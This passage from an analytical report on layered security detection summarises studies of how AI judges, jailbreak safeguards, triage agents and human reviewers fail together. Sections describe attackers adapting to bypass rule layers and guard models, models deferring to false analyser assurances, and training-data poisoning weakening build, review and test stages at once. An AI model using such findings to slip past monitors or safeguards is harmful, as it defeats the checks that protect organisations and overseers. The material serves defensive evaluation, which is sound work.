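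The second row is more surprising because the extra rules cut the rule layer's misses by a fifth but did not reduce the stack's misses at all. By the multiplication argument, the stack's misses should also have fallen by a fifth. Yang found that all four judges had already caught every harmful action that the extra rules newly caught in the cloud set. The few changes elsewhere involved no action that a three-judge stack had missed. The developers had improved the rules on cases that were already easy for language models.

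This result shows that a detector's accuracy can go up without any benefit to the system around it. It comes from one set of extra rules and fewer than 20 newly caught actions, which is too little to conclude that improving a detector is generally pointless. A SOC would learn more by running the new detector on attacks its current ones have missed.

The extra rules also expose a weakness in the count of equivalent layers. After the developers added them, the count for the rules and the Haiku judge on the cloud set fell from 2.0 to 1.8, even though the pair still missed two actions. The count fell because the rules had become more accurate, which lowered the number of misses the formula predicts. The count measures how independent the layers are, given their accuracy, so it should not replace the number of attacks that get through.

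### When one layer reads another's verdict

Yang's judges did not see one another's verdicts. In the pipelines described earlier, a language model reads other layers' findings before it decides, so a mistake in those findings can cause a mistake in its decision.

Detectors can also be linked less visibly, through shared information. Bishop and colleagues note that VirusTotal sent every submitted sample to all the antivirus vendors, which helped them improve their engines. The engines in that study were therefore learning from shared samples, and a SOC facing malware that nobody has shared yet may do worse than the results from the later days of the test suggest.

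Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, measured how far language models defer to the claims of a static analyser, a program that examines code without running it. The models had to decide whether a C or C++ function contained a security flaw. The study used 916 pairs of functions, each made up of a flawed version and the developers' fixed version. Eleven model configurations from four vendors carried out 16,572 audits in all.

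Liu and Gao kept each function the same and changed only the analyser's notes given to the model. Some notes were true, some falsely listed a missing safety check as present, and some falsely listed an existing check as missing. They compared false notes with true notes about the same operations to separate the effect of a wrong claim from the effect of having notes at all.

False assurances in the notes made some models less accurate. One DeepSeek model found 75% of the flaws when the notes were true and 64% when they falsely reported a check. Four of the seven models added later lost 13 to 19 percentage points. False warnings did not significantly reduce accuracy in any of the eleven configurations. The DeepSeek model even improved, correctly clearing 79% of the fixed functions after a false warning, compared with 67% after true notes.

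The models' written answers suggest why. When warned that a check is missing, a model looks for it, usually finds it, and dismisses the warning. An assurance gives it no reason to look. The DeepSeek model disputed at least 80% of false warnings but only 28% of false assurances. When explicitly asked to verify each claim, it refuted 79% of false warnings and 76% of false assurances, so it could usually spot a false assurance but often didn't check.

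The DeepSeek model, acting as the second layer, missed 25% of flaws when given true notes and 36% when given false assurances, so its miss rate rose in the cases where the first layer was wrong. Multiplying the first layer's miss rate by 25% would therefore understate the joint miss rate by almost a third. The error could be larger, because flaws that fool an analyser may also be harder for the model to detect.

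Giving the models all of the analyser's true notes raised accuracy by only about 2 percentage points, which could have been chance.

Telling the model to be careful did not reliably help. Rewording the assurances as claims that still needed checking raised detection by 18 points on the first set of functions, but by only 7 on a new set, where the gain was not statistically significant. It worked better to split the task into two calls to the model, the first to check each note against the code and the second to make the decision with the refuted notes clearly marked. On 300 new pairs of functions, this raised the DeepSeek model's detection under false assurances from 54% to 66%. For a model from Alibaba, the improvement was half as large and not significant.

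The size of the effect varied between samples. False assurances lowered the DeepSeek model's score by 8 points, rather than 11, across all the functions on which the researchers tested it in its plain form. The researchers also invented the false notes themselves, and anyone could have refuted them by reading the function. A real analyser's mistakes could be harder to spot.

Liu and Gao did not test alert triage, but a triage model is in much the same position when it reads that a reputation service rates an address as clean. If models treat such ratings as they treated the analyser's assurances, a second layer will mostly correct the first layer's false alarms and leave many of its misses uncorrected. A SOC can reduce this risk by having the second layer examine the evidence before it sees the first verdict, though this order did little against false assurances in Liu and Gao's trials.

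### Attackers who adapt to the defences

Attackers can also choose their inputs. In the three-detector example, criminals might notice that email attacks rarely work and switch entirely to stolen passwords. Detectors A and B together would then miss 1.96% of attacks instead of 1.02%, while A and C together would miss only 0.56% instead of 0.46%. A pair without a weak spot is therefore more useful against attackers who adapt than its average miss rate suggests.

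A more capable attacker who learns Yang's fixed rules could bypass that whole layer by writing harmful actions that match none of them. Only the judge would then remain, and the pair's miss rate would rise from 1.3% to about 10.5%, even if the new actions were no harder for the judge to catch. Yang did not test such an attacker and warns against counting on two layers when there is only one.

Alotaibi and Ahmed did test attackers who adapt, in August 2026, on safeguards against jailbreaks. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to do something its developers trained it to refuse. They argue that people who ask whether safeguards "fail together" may mean any of three questions:

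- Can an attacker achieve the same harmful results past each safeguard, using prompts tailored to each one?
- Do the safeguards fail on the same prompt?
- How much gets through when the attacker works against the assembled stack?

The three questions can have very different answers. If every harmful request can be worded to get past either of two safeguards, but each prompt that gets past one is caught by the other, their failures overlap completely by the first measure, which counts requests, and not at all by the second, which counts prompts. Neither measure predicts the answer to the third question.

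The experiment tested seven safeguards on Vicuna-7B, a small open model from 2023. Two were statistical checks on the prompt's text, and two were classifiers applied to the model's internal activity. A guard model, a separate language model trained to recognise harmful content, checked both prompts and answers. The last two were an added instruction that encouraged refusals and a method that had the model answer several altered copies of the prompt and then took a vote. An automated attacker tried to get 100 harmful answers past each safeguard, in three independent runs.

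**The same harms past each safeguard.** For the 15 pairs of safeguards that did not include the guard model, the lists of successful requests correlated at 0.49 to 0.65. That looks like a serious shared weakness. But the researchers had also attacked the model several times with no safeguard at all, and the results of those runs correlated with one another at 0.62 on average. No pair of safeguards was distinguishable from that level. As far as the data could show, swapping one safeguard for another changed which requests succeeded no more than running the same attack again. (The guard model's correlations were close to zero, but only because it blocked nearly everything and left few failures to compare.)

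The safeguards were still not independent, since a correlation of 0.62 is high. Some requests drew harmful answers from Vicuna more easily than others regardless of the safeguard, and this difference accounted for 71% of the average correlation. Without the undefended runs, the researchers might have attributed that part of the correlation to the safeguards rather than to Vicuna.

Alotaibi and Ahmed then gave every safeguard the same 800 attack prompts. Two safeguards blocked none of them, and their failures correlated perfectly, at 1.0, because both let through exactly what the undefended model would have. Two more blocked only 7 and 30 prompts, while the guard model blocked 786. A correlation table alone would not have shown that four of the seven layers blocked almost nothing, so Alotaibi and Ahmed recommend always including the undefended model in the comparison.

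Excluding the guard model, each of the other six safeguards let through between 65% and 75% of attacks on its own. Multiplying the six rates gives an estimate that about 14% of attacks would get past all six combined. A more careful estimate, based on the share of requests that had succeeded against every one of the six separately, is 47%. When the attacker worked against the combined safeguards, 57% of attacks succeeded, only about 7 percentage points fewer than against the best single safeguard.

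Adding the guard model cut the share let through to 2.3%, but the guard model alone let through only 3.0%, and the difference could easily be chance. The other six layers clearly raised the share of harmless prompts left unanswered, from 26% with the guard model alone to 83% with the full stack. Tested separately, the safeguards refused 60 of the 100 harmless prompts between them. The full stack refused another 23 that no safeguard had refused on its own, because some safeguards alter the prompt or the way the model answers.

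### A second attacker

When Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated the experiment with a different kind of automated attacker, which had about a thirtieth as many attempts, the guard model's miss rate rose from 3% to 19%. Based on the first experiment alone, a buyer would keep the guard model and drop the rest.

The second attacker did much worse than the first against every other safeguard, as its small number of attempts would suggest, but it happened to be good at producing requests that the guard model classified as harmless. Of the 64 attempts that got past the guard model for at least one attacker, 55 succeeded only for the second and 6 only for the first.

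| Safeguard | Let through, first attacker | Let through, second attacker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% |
| Guard model | 3% | 19% |
| Instruction encouraging refusals | 75% | 7% |

The ranking of safeguards reversed against the second attacker. The guard model was barely better than no safeguard, while an instruction that had been useless against the first attacker cut successful attacks by about two thirds. Each safeguard faced prompts tailored to it, so the rates come from different inputs, but differences this large are hard to explain that way. This result is the study's best argument for keeping several layers, because a layer that adds nothing against one attacker may stop the next. A SOC that tests with only one kind of attack can't identify such layers.

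It is unclear how well these numbers apply to current systems. Both protected models date from 2023 and are tiny by today's standards, and every attack was a single message rather than a conversation. Jailbreaks also differ from intrusions into a company's network. Automated graders decided which answers were harmful. When one of the researchers relabelled the hardest cases by hand, the attacks' measured success rate rose somewhat, but the conclusion about pairs of safeguards stayed the same.

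The other model, Llama 2, refuses harmful requests much more readily than Vicuna. On it, the six-layer stack again let through more attacks than the separate tests predicted, 6.3% compared with 1.3%. But too few attacks succeeded for the researchers to say anything useful about which safeguards failed together. Anyone testing good detectors will have the same problem. Overlap is easy to measure between layers that fail often, but Alotaibi and Ahmed know of no method that works well when the layers rarely fail.

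## Choosing and testing models for different failures

Teams that want their detectors to fail on different attacks can vary the vendor, the prompt, the kind of mechanism, the evidence each detector reads or the role each model plays. Varying the mechanism has produced the strongest results so far. For example, Yang's fixed rules and AI judge together missed about as few harmful actions as independent layers would. The other changes have had smaller or less certain effects, and few of the tests used security alerts.

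### New prompts, languages and vendors

Nogueira and colleagues made the most direct comparison, using their contest programs. They compared groups of five programs that all had the same model, programming language or prompt with groups that mixed at least two models, languages or prompts. The table shows how much a majority vote gained in each case, as a share of what it would have gained if the programs had failed independently.

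| What varied | Share of the gain, all five the same | Share of the gain, mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 24% | 44% |
| Programming language | 37% | 44% |
| Prompt | 42% | 44% |

Mixing models helped far more than mixing languages. Mixed groups gained more from voting than same-model groups, but they started from a lower level and were less reliable overall, passing every test in 91% of cases compared with 94%. The same-model groups probably did better because a model that can supply five programs that pass the first tests on a problem tends to be strong.

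Ron and colleagues also found that changing the programming language or the agent tool did little to make programs fail on different inputs. They had 146 pairs of missile programs in which the two programs used different languages and both failed at least once. In 81 of those pairs, the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs. The same was true of 65% of pairs written with the same agent tool and 55% of pairs written with different tools.

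Panels of AI judges show a similar pattern. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling for online shops, used 21 judge set-ups that differed in model and prompt. Errors correlated at 0.53 between judges from the same model family and at 0.34 between judges from different families, with an average of 0.36. A standard formula converts the average correlation *r* among *n* judges into a number of independent votes:

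effective votes = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

For *r* = 0.36, 21 judges are equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. The figure would have been 1.8 if every pair had been as similar as the same-family pairs, and 2.7 if every pair had been as different as the cross-family pairs. Mixing families therefore helps, but the remaining correlation means that no number of judges at *r* = 0.36 would be equivalent to more than 2.8 independent votes. The panel in *SynthAVE* was still more accurate than any of its members.

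The nine judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* had an average correlation of 0.39 and were worth about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The formula for effective votes does not reveal these shared failures because it uses only pairwise correlations.

### Choosing models by how they write

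Measuring shared failures normally requires a labelled set of difficult cases. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Ross Tieman and Evan Markou, September 2026) describes a way to shortlist models without one. Tieman and Markou gave 38 models the same 100 open-ended prompts, collected repeated answers, and measured how well two models' answers compress together.

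If *C*(*x*) is the size of answer *x* after compression, and *C*(*xy*) is the size of both answers joined and compressed as one file, then

compression distance = [*C*(*xy*) − smaller of *C*(*x*) and *C*(*y*)] / larger of *C*(*x*) and *C*(*y*)

Compression exploits repeated patterns, so two similar answers compressed together take up little more space than one alone. Suppose two answers compress to 400 and 500 bytes separately and to 700 bytes together. Their distance is (700 − 400)/500 = 0.6. Two identical answers would have a distance close to 0, and two with no patterns in common would have a distance close to 1.

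The length of the answers and their mix of characters also affect this distance. To remove that influence, Tieman and Markou made 20 copies of each answer with the bytes in random order and measured the distances between the scrambled copies. For each prompt, they fitted a line across all 703 pairs of models that predicts the real distance from the scrambled one. A pair's score is its average deviation from these lines. A positive score means that the two models arrange their text more differently than length and characters would explain. Without this correction, pairs with larger distances shared slightly more errors rather than fewer.

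The researchers then looked at how often each pair gave the same wrong answer on ten unrelated benchmarks. Pairs with higher scores shared fewer wrong answers on all ten, after adjustments for the models' accuracy and for how much their answers differed in meaning. The effect was modest, with an average rank correlation of −0.22 and a 95% interval from −0.31 to −0.12. It weakened to between −0.13 and −0.11 with better tools for measuring differences in meaning, and it was also weaker with some other compression programs.

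Next, they searched all 501,942 possible groups of five models for the 200 most diverse by this measure. Majority votes of those groups gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, about a tenth fewer than the 12.7 from equally accurate groups. Correct answers rose only from 71.6 to 72.4, because some votes that would have been wrong gave no answer instead, as no three models agreed.

The benefit could be smaller for detectors, because two detectors that miss the same attack do not disagree about it. If a flag from any one of five models is enough to stop an attack, the attack gets through only when all five miss it. Choosing diverse groups reduced how often all five models were wrong by only 0.39 questions per 100. The method needs no labelled attacks, so it is worth trying as a first filter. But Tieman and Markou did not test it on security alerts, so a SOC would still have to count shared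 misses itself.

### An auditor from another model family

If models from different families make different mistakes, one should be good at checking another's work. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 300 claims with a fixed set of evidence for each. In the system tested, two model roles propose quotations that support or contradict the claim, and ordinary software confirms that the quotations exist. An auditor then judges what each quotation shows without seeing the proposer's view of it. A fixed rule turns the accepted quotations into a verdict, or into an abstention if the auditor accepts none.

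The proposers used Qwen 3.5 27B, a model from Alibaba. The auditor was either the same model or Google's Gemma 4 31B. The researchers looked at claims that Qwen misjudged on its own and on which the full system reached a verdict. They expected the Gemma auditor to prevent more of these errors. The system was also wrong on 24 of 52 such claims (46%) with the Qwen auditor and on 32 of 59 (54%) with the Gemma auditor. The difference could be chance, but there is no sign that using an auditor from a different model family helped.

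The reason seems to be that the two large models tended to make the same mistakes. Pavlíček and colleagues scored the overlap in errors on a scale where 0 is what the models' accuracy alone would produce and 1 is complete overlap. The overlap was 0.78 between Qwen 27B and Gemma, but 0.52 between Qwen 27B and a smaller Qwen model with 9 billion parameters. Both large models often answered "not enough information" where the smaller one gave a definite answer. For example, one claim named two men jailed for throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence described the crime and the sentence but did not name the men. The small model correctly accepted the claim, while both large models answered "not enough information".

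Two intrusion detectors from different vendors could also miss the same attacks if both need unusually strong evidence before they flag anything. Pairing a cautious model with a more decisive one may therefore help more than pairing models from two vendors. In this study, when a system with large proposers and the small auditor could replace the large judge's verdicts, the number of claims judged correctly rose from 156 to 186, the largest gain of any combination. However, the small model alone also got 186 right, so using it from the start would have worked just as well.

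The choice of auditor, the model that rules on the evidence, mattered much more than the choice of proposers. Two versions of the system with the same auditor reached the same outcome on 85% to 95% of claims, whatever models proposed the quotations. So if a team can use a different model in only one role, it should probably be the auditor. The researchers ran each version once, using compressed models and instructions developed for the small Qwen model, which may have put the larger models at a disadvantage.

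### Different evidence and separate contexts

One model can also produce different errors if it looks at different evidence. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* compared five simple triage methods that all used GPT-4.1 and could all search the same logs. The methods differed in how many searches they made and how they reviewed the results. The best method caught 60% of the 225 attack alerts, but 199 of the alerts, or 88%, were caught by at least one method. All five missed the other 26, whereas they would all have missed only about nine if their errors had been independent.

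That is a large gain from a single model, and much of it seems to come from what each search happened to find. Four of the five methods dismissed at least 88% of the attack alerts for which their searches returned nothing. Acting on a flag from any of the five would also have produced false alarms on 143 of the 1,022 harmless alerts.

Giving models different representations of the same input has helped less. For example, the majority vote of Grasso and colleagues' three code-reading models was only slightly more accurate than their text model alone.

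A separate context means that the reviewing model doesn't see the reasoning behind the first verdict. In the triage study, reviewing in the same context made the verdicts worse overall. When GPT-4.1 criticised its own investigation, it corrected 16 wrong verdicts but overturned 79 correct ones. When it wrote and answered checking questions, it corrected 25 and overturned 132. The Judge agent in the study's own system also runs on GPT-4.1, but it doesn't see the investigating agent's private reasoning. It made the 31 corrections mentioned earlier and overturned no correct verdicts.

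The separate Judge reduced false alarms from 43 to 12, but the detailed results don't support crediting it with the drop in misses from 40.4% to 3.1%. In all 31 of its corrections, the Judge dismissed a harmless alert that the investigating agent had wanted to escalate. It never escalated an attack that the agent had dismissed, so the agent's own proposals must already have missed only 3.1%.

Requiring stronger evidence for the Judge to close an alert than to escalate it did not visibly reduce misses either. The Judge could have sent the investigating agent back for more evidence, but every investigation ended in the first round. A smaller test on 300 alerts had similar results. The investigating agent alone caught 50 of 54 attacks and raised five false alarms, while the full system also caught 50 and raised one.

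Most of the drop in misses must therefore have come from how the first agent investigated. Its instructions tell it to treat an empty search as an unanswered question, not as a sign that the alert is harmless. Only ten of its 225 attack investigations included an empty search, compared with 97 to 208 for the simpler methods. The agent also searched about twice as much before proposing to close an alert as before proposing to escalate one. The researchers had refined the agents' instructions using 170 other alerts from the same simulated incident, which may account for some of the improvement.

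Separate contexts cannot help when every agent has the same incomplete evidence. In a second simulated incident, the investigating agent searched for a web address that appeared only once in the logs, so it found only the original alert. The alert was part of a real attack, but all three reasoning agents dismissed it.

### One model that builds, defends and tests

Software teams increasingly use language models to write code, to review and monitor it, and to attack it in tests. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, July 2026) argues that these jobs stop being independent checks if related models do all of them. A model that tends to write a certain flaw has learned to treat that pattern as normal, so it may also miss the flaw in review and fail to test for it. An attacker who put poisoned examples into the training data could weaken all three stages.

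Existing standards for independent verification require separate teams, managers and budgets, but two companies could meet all those conditions and still use the same model. Ghanem lists six things that two roles might share: training data, base model, training method, surrounding tools and prompts, method of checking, and the standard they check against. Changing vendors mostly affects the training method and, to some extent, the base model.

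Ghanem proposes measuring the problem with a ratio:

coincident-failure ratio = reviewer's miss rate on the builder's own flaws / reviewer's miss rate on flaws from other sources

If a reviewer misses 30% of the builder's flaws and 15% of flaws planted by someone else, the ratio of the two miss rates is 2. A ratio of 1 indicates independence. Ghanem recommends calculating the ratio separately for each type of flaw, since a reviewer might be independent of the builder on memory errors but not on access rules.

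A high ratio could indicate a shared blind spot, but the builder's own flaws may also be subtler than the planted ones. Giving both sets of flaws to an unrelated reviewer would help distinguish these explanations. If that reviewer also misses twice as many of the builder's flaws as planted ones, the builder's flaws are probably just harder to find.

Ghanem describes the claim about all three roles as an untested hypothesis. The existing evidence covers narrower cases, such as separately generated programs that fail together and models that rate their own writing more favourably than people do. Ghanem also doesn't think that people have to do all the checking. A tool that halts a program when it uses memory incorrectly is not trained on code, so there is no reason to expect it to share a language model's blind spots. But it finds only memory errors, and no tool that compares software with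 its specification can find a mistake in the specification.

### Auditing the layers together

Vendor names and job titles don't reliably predict which detectors fail together, so a team has to test its own detectors. The following procedure combines the methods of the studies above.

1. Collect attacks and harmless alerts that nobody has used to build or tune any layer, and have two people label them separately. For one of Yang's test sets, a second annotator agreed with 193 of 224 labels, and the researchers dropped the other 31. Dropping disputed cases makes the labels more reliable, but it also makes the test easier than real work.
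2. Remove information that the layers will not have in use. When Yang showed one judge a human-written description of each action, its misses on the cloud-services set fell from five to zero, because the descriptions often gave away the answer.
3. Run every layer on the same cases with its normal prompt and settings, hiding the other layers' verdicts. Then run the whole pipeline as it works in practice. Record escalations separately from blocks.
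4. Count the attacks that every layer missed, both overall and for each type of attack.
5. Calculate an exact confidence interval for the joint miss rate.
6. Compare the pipeline with the best single layer on both misses and false alarms. To avoid rewarding luck, choose the layers on one half of the cases and compare them on the other half. Tieman and Markou similarly matched their groups of models on half of the questions, scored them on the rest, and repeated this over 20 random splits.
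7. Repeat the audit whenever a model, prompt or set of rules changes.

Suppose a team tests two layers on 300 attacks. Each layer misses 30, and no attack gets past both. The measured joint miss rate is zero, but the true rate could be higher. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no joint misses in 300 attacks is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

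*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1.0%

(A two-sided interval, which leaves 2.5% at each end, would reach 1.2%.) In a SOC that receives 100 attacks a day, a 1% rate means one successful attack a day. The multiplication argument also gives 1% for two layers that each miss 10%, so even a perfect result on 300 attacks can do little more than confirm that figure.

When a test finds no joint misses (attacks that every layer misses), the 95% upper bound on the joint miss rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of attacks. Three independent layers that each miss 10% of attacks should together miss 0.1%, and showing that a real system does as well would take about 3,000 attacks with no joint misses. The attacks also have to differ from one another, because 300 versions of the same phishing email are closer to one test than to 300.

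Comparing the pair with the best single layer gives a much clearer result in this example, because the pair missed nothing and each layer alone missed 30. The team still has to check how the pair handles harmless alerts. If each layer wrongly flags 5% of them and the two rarely flag the same ones, acting on either flag produces nearly twice as many false alarms as using one layer alone.

These results apply only to the models that answered during the audit, which may not be the ones the team requested. Yang requested Claude Opus 5 for one judge, but the service supplied Claude Opus 4.8 in 50 of 112 batches. In 36 of those 50, the only sign of the substitution was the version field in the response. The older model judged 79% of the harmful actions in the cloud-services set and 32% of those in another set, so any difference between the two sets' results partly reflects the difference between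 the models.

Yang had planned to use only the verdicts from whichever version answered most often. That would have left 279 of the 560 harmful actions, so Yang kept all the verdicts and also reported the results for each version.

Error rates can change greatly between versions of a model. Claude Sonnet 5 missed 95 of the 560 harmful actions and wrongly flagged 4 of the 379 harmless ones, while the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 and wrongly flagged 76. Verdicts recorded under one version name also varied with how Yang collected them. Opus 4.8 missed 48 harmful actions in one collection and 72 in another. The pattern of overlap was steadier, and in each collection the judges shared many more misses with one another than with the fixed rules.

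A team should log the model version named in every response, along with the date, prompt and settings, because the name in a configuration file may not identify the model that responds. For example, Yang's requests for "deepseek-chat" all went to a model called "deepseek-v4-flash". Yang's GPT-5.5 verdicts came from an older collection that did not record versions, so nobody can now check whether a single model produced them.

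## The human reviewer as a second check

A person who reviews a model's verdicts is another layer, so the pair's miss rate again depends on the share of the model's missed attacks that the reviewer also misses. That share may change if the reviewer has seen the model's verdict. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, automation bias can lead people to act on wrong advice and to overlook problems that the system failed to flag.

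Adding a human reviewer does not automatically improve on the machine. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which found that people and AI working together often did worse than the better of the two alone. People found it harder to improve the results when the AI was already more accurate than they were.

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine tested paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, and the evidence was much weaker when experts did something close to their real work. This gave some reason to hope that professional security analysts would resist automation bias.

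### Microsoft's phishing trial

Microsoft sells an AI agent that sorts emails that employees have reported as suspicious. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, tested it for the company on 167 outside security analysts. Each analyst classified 25 real emails as malicious or not, and Bono randomly assigned them to three groups:

- The control group (52 analysts) received the emails in random order and saw nothing from the agent.
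- The aware group (56 analysts) saw the agent's verdict on each email and a short justification. The emails that the agent called malicious came first.
- The blind group (59 analysts) received emails in the same order as the aware group but did not know that an agent had sorted them.

The agent had classified all 93 emails in the collection correctly, so Bono planted errors. In each aware analyst's queue, one of the five malicious emails carried a false "not malicious" verdict, with a justification that suited a similar harmless email. One of the 20 harmless emails carried a false "malicious" verdict. Bono told these analysts that the agent's "malicious" verdicts were right about 80% of the time and its "not malicious" verdicts about 95%. Analysts who worked in good faith earned between $35 and $85, depending on speed and accuracy.

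| Email | Agent's verdict | Control analysts who called it malicious | Aware analysts who called it malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Malicious | 82% | 88% |
| Malicious | Not malicious (planted) | 83% | 54% |
| Harmless | Not malicious | 35% | 14% |
| Harmless | Malicious (planted) | 48% | 54% |

Analysts who saw a false "not malicious" verdict missed 46% of those attacks, compared with 17% for analysts who saw no verdict. "Malicious" verdicts had much less effect, raising the share of analysts who agreed by only 6 percentage points whether the agent was right or wrong, and both differences could be due to chance. The aware group spent 53% more time on malicious emails than the control group. Bono concludes that analysts did not rubber-stamp the agent's "malicious" verdicts.

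Suppose the agent misses 20% of attacks, and analysts check every email it clears. If they see its verdicts, they miss 46% of the attacks it missed, so the pair misses 0.2 × 0.46 = 9.2% of all attacks. If they judge the emails without the verdicts, they miss 17% of those attacks, and the pair misses 0.2 × 0.17 = 3.4% of all attacks.

Both figures assume that every email the agent flags counts as caught. If analysts can also dismiss the agent's flags, as they could in the trial, they dismiss 12% of the attacks it found. The pair then misses 0.8 × 0.12 + 0.2 × 0.46 = 18.8% of attacks, hardly better than the 20% the agent misses alone.

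Each analyst saw only one planted miss, so the estimates are rough. The 95% interval for the 29-point increase in misses is about 12 to 46 points. For false "malicious" verdicts, it is about −13 to +25 points, so the trial cannot rule out a fair amount of rubber-stamping there too.

The order of the emails may also explain part of the increase. The aware group saw the planted misses late in the queue, among emails that were nearly all harmless, while the control group could see them at any point. The blind group saw the emails in the same order as the aware group but without the verdicts, so its miss rate would separate the effect of the order from that of the verdicts, but Bono does not report it.

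### Whether people should check what the agent clears

Microsoft's product closes the emails that the agent classifies as harmless, and analysts never see them. Bono argues that this is the right design, because analysts mostly agree with a "not malicious" verdict and reading those emails takes most of their time. Bono calculates that analysts who saw the verdicts and reviewed only flagged emails would find 6.5 times as many attacks per minute as the control group. With a less accurate agent and more malicious mail, they would find 3.1 times as many. In both cases, about 83% of the gain comes from skipping the cleared emails.

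The control group caught 83% of the attacks that Bono describes analysts as likely to let through, which weakens the argument. Analysts agreed with the agent so often at least partly because they could see its decisions. If nobody checks the emails the agent clears, every attack it misses gets through. Bono estimates that this design finds 70% of attacks when the agent misses 20%, compared with 79% for analysts working without an agent. Adjusting for experience shrank the gap to 4 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, but a trial of this size could easily fail to detect a real difference.

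Independent checking also produces more false alarms. The control analysts flagged 35% of ordinary harmless emails, while the aware analysts flagged 14%. The verdicts therefore seem to have made analysts more reluctant to flag any email, rather than much worse at telling attacks from harmless mail. In each queue, the agent cleared 19 harmless emails and one attack. At the trial's rates, analysts who judged those 20 emails without the verdict would on average catch 0.29 more attacks and raise about four more false alarms per queue, or about 14 extra false alarms for each extra attack caught.

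That trade-off is worthwhile if a miss does more than 14 times as much harm as a false alarm. The trial's scoring gave four points for a malicious email and one for a harmless email, so analysts who deferred to the agent on emails it had cleared would have scored higher than those who ignored it. Some of what looks like bias may therefore have been a sensible response to the scoring.

The trade-off gets much worse when missed attacks are rare. In the earlier example of 10,000 alerts a day, the triage model clears 9,415 alerts, of which 10 are attacks. If analysts judged all the cleared alerts without seeing the model's verdict, and behaved as they did in the trial, they would raise about 680 extra false alarms for each extra attack caught. Few SOCs could handle that many, even before counting the hours spent on review.

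### Keeping the reviewer's judgment independent

A SOC can instead have people review a random sample of the cleared alerts. Reviewers must not see the model's verdicts, and the sample should be mixed with flagged alerts so that reviewers can't guess them. The evidence for this approach is indirect and comes mainly from Bono's control group. Reviewing a sample also catches few attacks. If analysts review 200 of the 9,415 cleared alerts each day, they will see a missed attack about once every five days. The sample is more useful for finding out what kinds of attack the model misses. Adding a few known attacks to the queue, much as Bono did, would also show how many attacks the reviewers miss.

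The reviewer can also decide before seeing the machine's verdict. Liu and Gao cite research in which this reduced over-reliance. But people can still change their minds after seeing the verdict. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that pathologists working with AI systematically shifted their judgments towards the system's predictions. More experienced pathologists relied on the system less, which protects against bad advice but may also lead them to ignore good advice.

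In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), relying too little on the AI was a bigger problem than relying on it too much. Participants gave their own answer, then saw the AI's answer, and then an explanation. After seeing the AI's answer, they were right only 49.8% of the time, although the researchers had told them the AI was right about 76% of the time. Each additional point of initial confidence reduced the odds of switching to a conflicting AI answer by about 42%.

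A SOC could avoid both problems by saving the reviewer's first verdict and sending every disagreement with the model to someone else. If an analyst first called an alert malicious and then deferred to the model, the original warning would remain. This amounts to the any-one rule, so it would also add false alarms.

A system can also show reviewers the evidence the AI gathered but not its conclusion. Jain and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, tested this with online workers who fact-checked 1,918 sentences from the AI model Gemini. An AI fact-checker was right on 87.7% of the sentences, and a majority vote of the workers was right on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, the workers were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Using the workers' answers for only those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

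The researchers then compared ten forms of AI help. Showing workers search results and selected quotations, without the AI's reasoning or verdict, raised overall accuracy to 91.3%, which implies that they were right on about 85% of the uncertain sentences. Showing the AI's verdict, explanation and confidence made workers follow the AI too readily when it was wrong. As the workers gained practice, evidence alone stopped helping them, and the forms of help that pushed them towards an answer made them less accurate.

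A follow-up with harder and more varied questions was less encouraging. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared people with GPT-5-mini on reading, science, fact-checking and detecting deception. The people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of questions. Choosing between their answers by confidence raised accuracy from 68.9% for the AI alone to just 69.3%, because the AI was about as confident when wrong as when right.

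Xu and colleagues also showed people the AI's two most likely answers, with explanations, on the questions where it was least confident. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's own 37.7%. It rose by 17.4 points where the AI was right, but by only 5.3 points where the AI was wrong, which was not statistically significant. People were mostly adopting correct answers rather than catching mistakes. Neither study used security analysts, who know their own networks and might have more to add.

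The evidence that explanations reduce over-reliance is poor, although they are a popular remedy. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, explanations made participants more confident but not more accurate. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), neither explanations of the AI's verdict nor explanations of its uncertainty changed how confident people were in their decisions or how much they thought they relied on the AI. More active methods may work better. *First Impressions* (2026) cites a study of diabetes prediction in which explanations combined with guided reflection reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy.

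The same paper cites an experiment in which confidence scores helped people judge when to trust a model's housing estimates. In triage, a score is hard to use unless the analyst knows what level calls for action. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, suggest working this out from the costs of the two errors:

escalate if the probability of an attack ≥ cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

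If a miss does ten times as much harm as a false alarm, the threshold for acting on an alert is 1/11, or about 9%. An analyst who sees "30% likely to be malicious" might close the alert, although 30% is more than three times the threshold. Chowdhury and Tanvir simulated analysts who wait for 70% and found more misses, but they assumed this behaviour and did not test whether real analysts act this way. The threshold is right only if the probabilities are accurate.

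### What happens in working SOCs

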